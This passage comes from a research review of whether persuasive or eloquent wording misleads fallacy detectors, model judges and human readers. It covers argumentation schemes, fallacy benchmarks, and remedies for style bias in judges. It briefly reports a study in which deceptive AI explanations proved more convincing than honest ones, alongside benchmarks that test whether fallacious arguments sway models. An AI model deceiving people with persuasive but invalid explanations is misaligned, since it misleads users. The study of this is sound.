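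Walton starts from argumentation schemes, the common patterns of everyday inference. In the scheme for expert opinion, one concludes that a claim is true because an expert in its subject asserts it. Experts are sometimes wrong, so the conclusion is only provisional. Each scheme has critical questions, checks that an argument must pass to be a good instance of the scheme. The table applies the six questions for expert opinion to an advertisement that names someone who recommends a skin cream for acne.

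| Critical question | Applied to the skin cream |
|---|---|
| Expertise | How much does this person know? |
| Field | Is skin disease their subject? |
| Opinion | Did they say that the cream clears acne, or something that implies it? |
| Trustworthiness | Are they honest, or is the manufacturer paying them? |
| Consistency | Do other skin specialists agree? |
| Backup evidence | Does their opinion rest on evidence, such as a trial? |

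A dermatologist who has studied the trials could pass all six questions. A film star who thinks the cream cured her acne fails the one about field, however sincere she is. Both arguments have the same form, and people often take the shortcut of judging by form alone, believing a claim because an expert made it. Walton accepts that such shortcuts are useful and often right. They lead to errors when people skip a question that the argument would have failed.

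Walton is less sure what to call an advertisement that passes the film star off as a dermatologist. The advertisement's inference is fine but its premise is false, and logicians usually reserve "fallacy" for a bad inference. A model judge can notice from the text alone that an expert is speaking outside their field, but it can catch a false credential only if it knows who the person is.

Walton considers it more serious when an arguer treats the expert as infallible and answers every doubt with "you're not an expert", which stops anyone from asking the critical questions. Very confident prose might have a similar effect by making the questions seem unnecessary to a reader. But Walton is describing a tactic in conversation, and we can only find out by experiment whether a style of writing has that effect on a model.

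The speed-limit fallacy also fits the account. It infers a cause from a correlation but leaves open the question of whether something else could explain the drop in injuries. Walton lists twelve fallacies that correspond to schemes, but others, including equivocation and begging the question, don't seem to fit any. Tests built on schemes therefore omit them.

### Sound arguments that resemble fallacies

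A detector that recognized only the scheme would flag the dermatologist as readily as the film star. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) argue in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* that standard tests would rarely expose this. Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) describe one such test, CoCoLoFa, in *A Dataset of News Comments with Common Logical Fallacies*. It contains 7,706 comments on 648 news articles, and each comment is labeled with one of eight fallacies or with "none".

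Singh and colleagues had two annotators examine 183 items labeled "none" (no fallacy) from CoCoLoFa and three similar collections. Only three were sound arguments that used the same scheme as one of the fallacies. Another 95 were arguments of other kinds, and 85 were not arguments. A detector could flag every appeal to an expert as a fallacy and still score well, because the tests contain almost no sound appeals to experts.

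To create the missing arguments, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two comments from scratch for each fallacious one, on the same topic, at about the same length and in the same casual style. The matched argument kept the fallacy's scheme and conclusion but answered the critical question that the fallacy had failed. If the original cited a talk-show host on climate change, for instance, the matched argument might cite a climatologist. The control argument was also meant to be sound but used a different scheme, such as generalizing from a sample. Another model then removed the failures, leaving 655 matched arguments and 738 controls for CoCoLoFa. Singh and colleagues call the collection Scheme Foils.

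The main detector was ModernBERT, a small language model trained on CoCoLoFa to choose between the eight fallacies and "none". It wrongly flagged 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's own "none" comments but 58.9% of the matched arguments. Unsound matched arguments can't explain the difference, because three people checked a sample of 56 and found 53 of them sound, and ModernBERT flagged 30 of those 53.

ModernBERT labeled 85.9% of the controls with the fallacy that corresponds to the scheme they used, and only 0.4% with the fallacy in the original comment. For example, if a sound generalization replaced a bad appeal to authority, ModernBERT usually labeled it a hasty generalization.

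The 85.9% figure shows that ModernBERT recognizes schemes, but not that the schemes caused its alarms. Gemini was instructed to check that a reader would identify the assigned scheme for the controls but not for the matched arguments, which probably made the scheme conspicuous in the controls. Some of the controls were also bad arguments: a panel found only 31 of a sample of 40 sound. Finally, a detector that raises a false alarm has to name a fallacy whatever caused the alarm, and the scheme is the obvious guide to which one.

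Comments written by people provide better evidence on that point. Singh and colleagues found 13 sound arguments in the existing collections that used a fallacy's scheme, and ModernBERT flagged seven of them. It flagged only 21 of 110 arguments that used other schemes and 5 of 85 items that weren't arguments. The sample of 13 is small, but machine-written prose can't explain the difference.

Scheme Foils measures false alarms, whereas a hidden fallacy is one that the model misses. When ModernBERT misclassified a fallacy in CoCoLoFa's original test set, it chose "none" 76.9% of the time and a different fallacy otherwise. It could tell the types apart fairly well but mainly had trouble deciding whether there was a fallacy.

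If a detector relies on the scheme, the effect of eloquence should depend on whether it makes the scheme easier or harder to see. Adding "as every expert knows" would make an appeal to authority easier to flag. A long story that mentions the expert's opinion only in passing might hide the appeal. Singh and colleagues did not test either possibility, because all their new arguments were in the same casual style.

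### Language models as detectors

Singh and colleagues also gave the CoCoLoFa items to three language models that weren't specially trained for the task and answered without step-by-step reasoning. One prompt listed the eight fallacies and asked for a label or "none". Another asked only whether the argument committed a logical fallacy, yes or no. For the yes-or-no prompt, the last column gives the percentage of matched arguments flagged minus the percentage of ordinary comments flagged.

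| Detector | Ordinary comments flagged, list prompt | Matched arguments flagged, list prompt | Difference, yes-or-no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | −33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | −25.6 |

With the list, the two Claude models flagged matched arguments more often than ordinary comments, but by a much smaller margin than ModernBERT did. Qwen flagged both about equally often. With the yes-or-no question, Qwen and both Claude models flagged matched arguments less often than ordinary comments.

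Singh and colleagues' explanation is that most ordinary comments don't resemble any of the eight fallacies, so a model that has to name one tends to answer "none". With a yes-or-no question, the model can flag a comment without naming a fallacy. Some of the extra flags may be correct, because an ordinary comment can contain a flaw that isn't on the list, whereas Gemini wrote the matched arguments to be sound.

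The models still recognized schemes very well. They gave the controls the label for their own scheme 70 to 86 points more often than the label for the original comment's fallacy. But the evidence that they mistake the scheme for the flaw is weaker than for ModernBERT. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 62% of the matched arguments even with the list, so it can't have been relying on the scheme alone. A better measure would compare how often a model flags the original fallacies with how often it flags their matched counterparts. A model that flagged 90% of the fallacies and 38% of the matched arguments would raise too many false alarms, but it would clearly be responding to the flaw as well.

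An earlier paper, *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026), suggests that an authoritative tone may make detectors more likely to label an argument fallacious. Singh read through CoCoLoFa and found that detectors often flagged sound comments that had an authoritative tone or used words such as "therefore". Singh then collected 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit, half of them sound. About 60% of the sound ones contained similar phrases, such as "experts say". With simple, everyday prompts, two Llama models wrongly flagged 54% to 74% of the sound arguments, but they did much better with carefully designed prompts.

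That would fit Lukassen and colleagues' finding that recent judges mark answers down for invented citations. However, Singh noticed the pattern by reading and didn't test the same argument in different tones, so the flagged comments may have had something other than tone in common.

Some false alarms may also be reasonable disagreements. Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy* objects to lists of fallacies because good and bad instances of a pattern often look alike and differ only by degree, which is close to Hahn and Oaksford's view. A climatologist's opinion on carbon taxes, for example, is better evidence than a talk-show host's but worse than an economist's. Two people labeled 100 arguments that GPT-4 wrote for Singh, each meant to be clearly sound or clearly fallacious, and disagreed about 16. Wording probably has the most influence in cases like these, and a test that accepts only "fallacy"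 or "none" measures that influence crudely.

### Several wordings of the same comment

Touché, a series of competitions for software that analyzes arguments, ran a fallacy task in 2026 that comes closer to an experiment on wording. According to Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), the organizers took comments from Reddit and chose the non-fallacious ones because they resembled a fallacy. They supplied each comment in three forms: the original, a "base" version that makes sense without the rest of the thread, and an "enhanced" version that makes the fallacy or scheme explicit. The enhanced version was produced with knowledge of the correct label.

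In one example, the writer gives up on Hondas because a friend's died at 80,000 miles and the writer's own had transmission trouble. The enhanced version adds that the two cars are "all the proof anyone needs" and calls every Honda "a ticking time bomb". It is more forceful and emotional, and its fallacy is easier to see.

The scores follow the same pattern. In the official results, Touché (2026) lists a best score of 0.807 for systems that used the base text and 0.957 for those that used the enhanced text. The scores combine accuracy on fallacious and non-fallacious comments, and range from about 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy.

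The results do not show that forceful wording exposes fallacies. A simple program that looks only at which words occur scored 0.884 on the enhanced text, higher than any system scored on the base text, so many of the labels must have been predictable from word choice alone. The rewriting also changed the arguments. For example, "Every Honda ever made is unreliable" is a stronger claim than the original complaint that the brand is overrated, and two broken cars support it even less.

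Singh and colleagues ran ModernBERT on the non-fallacious comments alone, so every flag was a false alarm. It flagged 24.6% of the originals, 26.2% of the base versions and 36.6% of the enhanced ones. Ordinary rewriting made little difference, while making the scheme explicit raised the rate by about ten points. A detector that relies on the scheme would behave this way. But of the base comments ModernBERT flagged, only 15.1% got the label of the fallacy that the organizers thought they resembled, so many of its false alarms on real comments may have another cause.

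### Emotional rewriting and human readers

Testing whether wording hides a fallacy requires changing the wording but not the reasoning. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) did this with human readers in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*. They started with 200 short fallacies of five types, originally from educational websites. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B, wrote 800 emotional versions by adding a personal story, a vivid image, or loaded words. Three crowd workers read each text and either named its fallacy or chose "none".

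| | Original fallacies | Emotional versions |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that readers judged fallacious | about 91% | about 86% |
| Score for naming the right fallacy (maximum 1) | 0.563 | about 0.48 |

The naming score fell by 14.5% in relative terms. It was lowest, at 0.380, when Qwen3-32B inserted loaded words. Readers tended to do better on versions with more added text, so extra length doesn't explain the decline. Chen and colleagues suggest that adding a story or an image usually leaves the original argument intact, while loaded words are scattered through the argument itself.

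These effects are modest, and some of the decline may come from accidental changes to the arguments. In a preliminary check of eight models and four ways of adding emotion, people found that 89% of the rewrites preserved the fallacious reasoning. The researchers then kept the four models that did best within their families and dropped a technique that often disrupted the reasoning, so the main study probably had fewer faulty rewrites. But even a few could matter when the fall is only five percentage points. One of the paper's examples changes the premise by turning people who "don't like" K-pop into people who "hate" it.

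The texts also included no sound arguments, so emotional language may have made readers more reluctant to call anything a fallacy, even if they saw the flaws just as clearly. This reluctance probably can't explain the whole result, because the naming score fell by more than the share of texts judged fallacious. Readers also seem to have confused one fallacy with another more often.

Readers' own emotions were associated with larger differences than the rewriting was. The naming score was 0.28 for readers who felt fear and 0.34 for those who felt sadness, compared with 0.44 for those who felt nothing in particular and 0.53 for those who felt enjoyment. But the experimenters didn't control what readers felt, and a reader who was taken in by an argument may have been more likely to feel afraid as a result. Readers also found arguments much more convincing when they saw no fallacy in them. Even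 so, the emotional versions were only slightly more convincing than the originals on average, probably because readers still judged most of them fallacious. (How people and models rate emotional arguments more generally is a question for the next section.)

Chen and colleagues leave the effect of emotion on models to future work. Their texts could be used to test it if someone added plain and emotional versions of sound arguments that use the same schemes. A detector would then label all four kinds of text. If emotional language hides flaws, the detector should flag emotional fallacies less often than plain ones, without a similar drop for sound arguments. If both rates fell together, emotional language would just be making the detector flag fewer arguments overall, whether sound or fallacious.

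Whether persuasive wording hides fallacies from models is hard to predict from the evidence on judges. The judges in Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 study usually rejected an answer once it contained planted errors in reasoning, but they were also biased against emotional language. A detector with the same bias might flag more emotional fallacies than plainly worded ones. It would look better at finding fallacies, but it would also flag more sound arguments that use emotional language.

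### Fallacies that change a model's answer

Two benchmarks test whether fallacious arguments can change a model's mind. The older one is LOGICOM, which Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* GPT-3.5 argued for 200 claims on controversial topics, and either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 responded. In some debates, a helper model rewrote the persuader's messages to include fallacies. GPT-3.5 ended up convinced of 37% of claims when the persuader used fallacies and 29% when it argued normally. For GPT-4, the figures were 67% and 37%. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 41% and 69%, but these rates imply 28% and 81%.)

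The helper's instructions listed "false information" among the tactics it could use. A model that accepted an invented fact and drew a sensible conclusion from it would therefore count as fooled by a fallacy, although its only mistake was to accept a false premise. The topics also had no agreed answers, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily an error. For these reasons, the results don't establish that GPT-4 was worse at recognizing bad reasoning.

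The newer benchmark LoFa avoids the problem of disputed topics by using factual questions. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) first check that a model answers a question correctly, then that it doesn't accept the false answer when someone merely asserts it. If the model passes both checks, they present up to three arguments for the false answer, all using the same type of fallacy, and repeat the question after each one. A model's resistance is the share of these trials in which it has not adopted the false answer after three arguments.

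The models tested were all fairly old. Within the Llama 3.1 family, average resistance to fallacies rose with model size, from 60% for the smallest to 77% for the largest. The type of fallacy mattered more. The largest Llama resisted slippery-slope arguments 88% of the time but equivocation, in which a word changes meaning partway through, 29% of the time. GPT-4 resisted appeals to authority in 39% of trials on one set of questions and in 71% to 79% on the other three. On the set where it did worst, prompting it to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about 2 points.

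LoFa's arguments also contain invented evidence, which a model playing a "pseudoscientist" supplied to the writers. The earlier check used an assertion without evidence. When a model accepted the false answer at the last stage, the cause could therefore have been the fallacy, the invented evidence or repetition. Separating these causes would require a non-fallacious argument for the same false answer, based on the same invented facts.

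Even with that control, LoFa would measure whether a model keeps its answer, not how well it judges the argument. A model can keep the right answer because it has memorized the fact, without detecting a flaw in the argument against it. It can also identify an argument as weak and still change its answer, much as some judges in earlier experiments correctly described a text's faults and then chose it. Experimenters could measure how often each happens by asking the model, after every argument, what the answer is and whether the argument gives any good reason to believe its conclusion.

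## Whether people separate eloquence from logic better than models

Developers usually check a model judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Agreement is good evidence that the judge follows the reasoning only if the people followed it too. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of arguments and choose the better argument in 80 pairs but a more eloquent, worse one in the other 20. A judge that copies all their choices, including the 20 mistakes, would score 100% on agreement, while a judge that is always right would score only 80%.

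The human choices used in training may also explain some of the models' biases, but they can't explain them fully. Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Reward models disagreed with people more than half the time about jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time about list formatting, which people also like.

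### Rating the logic of comments

In Nahar and colleagues' study of source labels, people and models rated the same comments on the same scale, so their ratings can be compared directly. The table shows how much higher each group rated sound comments than fallacious ones. The figures for people use their average rating of sound comments, 3.84.

| Rater | Sound minus fallacious |
|---|---|
| People who saw no label | about 1.4 |
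| People told that a human wrote the comments | about 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.66 |

People were better than all three models at separating sound comments from fallacious ones when the comments had no label, but worse than all three when they thought a human had written the comments. Some of the difference may come from how freely each rater uses the ends of the scale. People were most lenient towards hasty generalizations and false dilemmas, while models were most lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. Neither group's confidence gave much warning of mistakes. People's confidence averaged about 3.9 out of 5 for both sound and fallacious comments, and the models' averages were higher, between about 4.0 and 4.7.

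There is also some evidence that people notice invalid reasoning when someone is trying to deceive them. In an experiment reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people rated how much they believed news headlines after reading an AI system's explanation of its verdict on each one. An explanation was logically invalid if it could be true while the verdict was false. People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid, with a regression coefficient of −0.35. (One sentence in the paper calls this an increase, but the heading and the negative coefficient both indicate a decrease.) The coefficient for true headlines was similar, at −0.31, but not statistically significant.

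Neither experiment varied eloquence, so people who can spot a fallacy in plain prose might still miss it in better prose.

### Making an argument more or less emotional

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, directly varied how emotional arguments were. They started with 250 pairs of arguments in English and German, taken from parliamentary debates, an online debate portal and other collections. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of the same topic, but one was emotional and the other was not. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument to be calmer and the calm one to be more emotional. Crowd workers rated a sample of the rewrites an average of 4.5 out of 5 for keeping the content.

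People then judged which argument was more convincing in the original pair and in three versions with one or both arguments rewritten. Chen and Eger didn't ask anyone to compare an argument with its own rewrite, because people might then answer based on whether they thought emotion *should* count.

People's preferences stayed the same in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the collection, and those of 11 models in about 48% to 68%. When people's preferences changed in the parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by 8 percentage points on average. In a set of German arguments on subjects such as health, law and finance, emotion hurt more often than it helped (30% against 14%). Ten of the 11 models were more likely to prefer an argument when it became more emotional.

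The similar totals are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody judged the same unchanged pair twice and some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. On the debate portal's arguments, emotion helped and hurt about equally often (around 18% each), as random changes of mind would. The models also had an advantage, because each model's verdict was the majority of five runs, while the human figures are averages over individuals.

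Models and people often differed about particular arguments even though their totals were similar. Chen and Eger scored how well each model predicted the majority human verdict, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing among three options gets about 0.33. The models scored between 0.32 and 0.49. They probably could not have scored very high, because all annotators agreed on at most 16% of comparisons in any collection.

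The two arguments in each pair had different content, but Chen and Eger had no measure of which was sounder. Someone whose preference never changed could have been following the logic or could simply have preferred one side's examples.

### Winning over a crowd and winning a debate

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* seems to provide the missing measure of whether people separate eloquence from logic better than models. Thirteen computer science students and nine model configurations used a platform called PERSUASIO to hold 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The configurations were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each working alone, as a team of agents, or as a team that could look up arguments in a database.

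The platform uses formal rules for dialogue that Prakken published in 2006. A debater can make a claim, ask why, give reasons, question a claim, concede a point or retract one. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw. A model has to classify each sentence as one of these moves. GPT-4o did this for the students, and the model debaters did it for themselves, so a model debater in effect decided whether it had lost.

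A debater can win under these rules without having the sounder argument, because the procedure doesn't check whether premises are true or support the conclusion. An honest debater who acknowledges a better argument loses at once, and a stubborn one who never concedes can't lose. The researchers acknowledge that some models may be more willing to concede than others.

For the other ranking, crowd workers read four-turn excerpts from two debates and chose the speaker with the more persuasive arguments. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts, giving 9,702 judgments. All nine model configurations finished above every student. The table shows some of the largest differences between the two rankings.

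| Debater | Rank by crowd | Rank by formal result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with database | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium, alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

The researchers conclude that models are better at rhetoric than at formal argument, while students were competitive on the formal measure. But the models still did better than most students on that measure, with an average rank of 8 compared with 14 for students. The lowest-placed model was 14th of 22.

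Pair counts calculated from the published rankings show that the two lists order 27 of the 117 model-student pairs differently, compared with 22 of the 36 pairs of models and 39 of the 78 pairs of students. Unrelated rankings would differ on about half of all pairs, so both lists generally place models above students but otherwise look unrelated. Crowd appeal may have nothing to do with winning under the rules, or the formal ranking may be mostly noise, because each student took part in only a handful of debates and many pairs of debaters never met. Mistral Medium working alone, which came second, never faced a student. The researchers ran no significance tests.

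The crowd workers also often disagreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.188. Combining thousands of their choices still gave a stable ranking, and people of different ages, genders and political leanings produced similar rankings. Averaging removes random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a bias that most raters share. If nearly everyone is a little too impressed by fluent prose, adding more raters won't correct for it.

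### Replies that changed someone's mind

A person's own report that an argument changed their mind is more specific than the label "more persuasive". On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to a reply that changes it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* uses 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same post, but only one won a delta. Eight models, playing the original poster, read each reply separately and decided whether it had changed their view.

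The true positive rate is the share of successful replies that a model accepted, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuccessful ones it accepted. Because half the replies were successful, Cohen's kappa is the first rate minus the second. The rates in the table are calculated from the paper's error figures.

| Model | Role | True positive rate | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
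| GLM-4.7 | Poster | 38% | 27% | 11 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Poster | 57% | 44% | 13 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Poster | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Observer | 24% | 17% | 6 points |

GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, had a kappa of 0.178, which means it was right about 59% of the time. The models differed much more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they identified the successful replies. All eight accepted fewer replies when they predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers than when they played the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted most replies as the poster but few as an observer.

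If anything, posters seem to have been swayed more than the models by pure emotion, as well as by the confident delivery mentioned earlier. Only about 60 replies relied on emotion alone, but they changed the poster's mind 42% of the time, while the models accepted 24% of them on average. Replies that combined reasoning, emotion and claims to credibility persuaded posters 57% of the time, and the models accepted 66% of them. These results are correlations, though, and GPT-5.1 classified the appeals in each reply.

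A model that has low agreement with posters may still be a good judge of arguments, because a delta records one person's reaction, which may depend on what they already knew or whether they read the reply properly. The researchers also didn't have other people guess who would win a delta, and a stranger might have done no better than GPT-5.5. The models agreed with each other more than with the posters, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.55, so they seem to share some standard of their own. We can't tell from deltas whether that standard is closer to soundness.

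### Model-written reasons for right and wrong answers

Questions with a correct answer make it clearer when an argument has misled someone. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 common-sense questions, with the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for each answer and another against it. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was "bedroom", and GPT-4o argued against it by saying that many households share their bedrooms.

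People and 17 models rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows how their average ratings changed after they read an argument, averaged over the two tests that supplied the questions.

| Rater | Argument for: correct answer | Argument for: wrong answer | Argument against: correct answer | Argument against: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.35 | +0.46 | −1.24 | −0.47 |
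| OpenAI models | +0.26 | +0.96 | −1.72 | −0.75 |
| Other models | +0.37 | +0.87 | −1.15 | −0.46 |

After reading an argument for a wrong answer, the models raised their ratings of that answer about twice as much as people did. Arguments against an answer affected OpenAI's models most, perhaps because GPT-4o had written the arguments. The other models responded to these arguments about as much as people did.

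People who read an argument for a correct answer rated it lower than people who read no argument. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious after all. But the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so a difference between the two groups of raters might also explain part of the gap.

The gap between a judge's ratings of correct and wrong answers shows how well it tells them apart, and by that measure people did no better than the models. Without any arguments, people rated correct answers 1.85 points above wrong ones. When both answers came with an argument in favour, the gap was 1.04, a fall of 44%. It fell by 37% for OpenAI's models and by 44% for the other models. Giving raters arguments against each answer as well as for it didn't restore the original gap, which was then about 1.2 points for people.

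A change in a rating isn't always a mistake, since an argument can remind someone of a possibility they had overlooked. The experiment also varied which side an argument took, not how well it was written, so it can't show how much of the effect came from GPT-4o's fluent prose. Argument length had almost no relation to how far ratings moved.

### Debating well and judging debates

A model could be good at writing persuasive arguments but not at assessing them. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) examined both abilities using 51 debates. In 38 debates, a person debated ChatGPT or a version of GPT-4 Turbo that followed formal debating rules, and in the other 13, both sides were models.

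The models could persuade people. De Wynter and Yuan turned the transcripts into audio, so that nobody could judge the debaters by their typing, and played the recordings to three groups of five listeners. Listeners who didn't know that AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for the two groups who knew. With only 15 listeners, the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference fits Nahar and colleagues' finding that people check an argument less carefully when they think a human wrote it.

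Four other models and five professional annotators then annotated the transcripts. They judged whether each argument gave reasons for its thesis, whether the reasons were consistent and relevant, how strong the argument was, and who won. The models' average agreement with people was poor, with a weighted kappa of at most 0.3. GPT-4o did best, reaching 0.6 on whether reasons were consistent and relevant. But all four models most often answered that an argument gave no reasons, whereas people usually found some.

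The models' verdicts also didn't follow reliably from their own scores. People declared the side with their higher total for argument strength the winner 73% of the time, while models did so 55% of the time, with DeepSeek R1 lowest at 35%. On average, the models picked the second debater in 62% of debates, compared with 37% for people. When a person debated a model, the model went second, so this could be a preference for writing by models or for whoever speaks second.

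De Wynter and Yuan's conclusion that models don't understand the debates goes further than their evidence. They deliberately used different models to debate and to annotate, so they didn't show that any one model could debate but not annotate. The human annotators also had a trial round and helped improve the instructions, while the models mostly worked from the finished rubric and some examples. All the models tested are also well behind current ones.

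The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.86 on the questions about reasons and arguments but only 0.41 on who had won. A developer who wants to know whether a model judge follows the reasoning would therefore do better to compare it with trained people's answers to narrow questions, such as whether a reason is relevant, than with a crowd's opinion of which side was more convincing.

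## Whether reasoning, plain rewording or argument reconstruction removes the effect

A remedy can make a judge less sensitive to wording (lower $\beta$) or better at detecting which argument is sounder (higher $\Delta \hat{S}$). Both help prevent an override, which occurs in the earlier inequality when $\beta \, \Delta R > \alpha \, \Delta \hat{S}$. When two arguments are equally sound, only a lower $\beta$ helps, because there is no difference in soundness to detect. A remedy can therefore make a judge much more accurate without making it any less likely to pick the more eloquent of two equally sound arguments.

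### Warnings and bias detectors

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore style. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, tested warnings of this kind alongside a second model that checks the judge's verdict for bias. Each test put the correct answer at a disadvantage. The table gives the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-70B still chose it.

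| Disadvantage | No remedy | Warning | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer is much shorter | 56.2% | 57.6% | 94.0% |
| A note says that 90% of people prefer the wrong answer | 65.6% | 66.4% | 71.0% |
| The correct answer sounds sad or frustrated, the wrong ones cheerful | 86.1% | 85.6% | 90.0% |

The warning changed accuracy by 1.4 points at most. In mathematics grading, too, Hwang and colleagues found that prompts against persuasion removed only part of its effect. A warning doesn't help a judge find the flaw in an argument or decide how far to correct its first impression.

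To build the detector, Yang and colleagues had a large reasoning model explain why verdicts were or were not biased, then trained smaller models on about 1,670 of these explanations. The detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict. If it reports bias, the judge receives its analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector reports no bias or the process reaches a set limit.

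The gain in the first row probably overstates how good the detector is. In that test, the correct answer was always a bare final result and the wrong one was a worked solution, so a detector could do well without checking any mathematics if it flagged every case where the judge chose the longer answer. Yang and colleagues saw this pattern in detectors trained only on yes-or-no labels, and they trained the final version on explanations partly to avoid it. But the detector also helped on factual questions, even though its training for this bias had used only mathematics.

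The analysis may also help for a reason unrelated to bias. When GPT-4o received only the detector's decision on whether its verdict was biased, its accuracy on the short-answer test rose from 71.6% to 76.4%. With the full analysis, accuracy rose to 91.2%. The analysis compares the answers, so it also gives the judge a second assessment of which one is right. For arguments, this would help only if the detector could find a flaw that the judge had missed.

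### Step-by-step reasoning

A judge that must reason before answering has more opportunity to check the argument. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine remedies using five judges released in 2024 and 2025. One test presented the same answer in markdown, with headings and bullet points, and in plain prose. Another paired an answer with a padded version that was on average nearly three times as long. The right verdict was always a tie, so the tests measure which answer a judge favors when neither is better.

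The preference score for formatting is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one, and the length score is calculated the same way. A score of 0 means no overall preference. The third column covers a sample of 30 questions that people also judged.

| Judge | Formatting preference | Chose formatted text in the sample | Length preference | Length preference with step-by-step reasoning |
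|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | −0.04 | +0.26 |

Four of the five judges chose the formatted text in 73% to 97% of the sample, while people chose it 57% of the time. Only two people took part, one of them Soumik, and they agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs. Some of the judges' preference may be reasonable, because it was strongest for technical and factual questions, where headings and lists are most useful, and weakest for creative writing.

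Step-by-step reasoning lowered the formatting score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. No other remedy in the comparison lowered it as much, but both judges still clearly preferred formatted text. Reasoning did not correct the preference for length, which differed in direction between model families even without reasoning. Four of the five length scores rose, and GPT-4o went from almost no preference to a clear preference for padding. With 50 pairs, the smaller changes may be noise.

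Reasoning had a larger effect on agreement with human verdicts. On ordinary pairs of answers, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose from 58.0% to 65.2%. On pairs in which the worse answer was superficially appealing, its accuracy rose from 74% to 87%. But its share of ties on the ordinary pairs fell from 24% to 4%, although people had called 24% of these pairs a tie. Reasoning seems to have made the judge better at finding differences that matter, but also more willing to pick a winner when there weren't any.

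A remedy can improve a model's agreement with people while worsening its style bias. Soumik's most successful remedy for ordinary pairs combined reasoning with scores on five criteria and showed each pair in both orders, declaring a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement to 69.5%, but also raised its formatting bias score from 0.68 to 0.73, so a developer who checked only agreement would have wrongly thought the bias had fallen.

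*Judging the Judges* tests prompts that ask for reasoning. Some models also have a built-in feature that lets them reason at length before they answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares small Qwen 3 models with this feature on and off. With reasoning on, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat comparisons and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning tasks. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below the 50% expected from guessing on the difficult chat comparisons, with or without reasoning.

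Jayarao and colleagues also had another model lengthen the worse answer in each pair. Because one answer really is better, this tests whether length overrides quality. The 4-billion-parameter model's consistency score was 73.9 without reasoning and 83.5 with it. The score could improve without any change in the model's preference for long answers, because a judge that identifies the right answer more often will also keep choosing it more often. That would explain why reasoning helped against length here but not in Soumik's ties.

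Neither study varied confidence or emotional tone. In Zahraei and colleagues' tests, reasoning sometimes worsened a different bias, the prior-belief effect.

### Rewriting the argument in plain words

Style neutralization means rewriting a text in plain wording before the judge sees it. The eloquent speed-limit fallacy might become: "The town lowered the speed limit on ten streets. Within a year, injuries there fell by 30%. In the same year, ambulance call-outs to those streets fell by 28%. The lower limit certainly caused the fall." This version drops the mention of courage and the description of the call-outs as a "grim run". It keeps "certainly" because "beyond all doubt" was part of the original claim. If every argument is rewritten this way, eloquence should have little effect on the judge.

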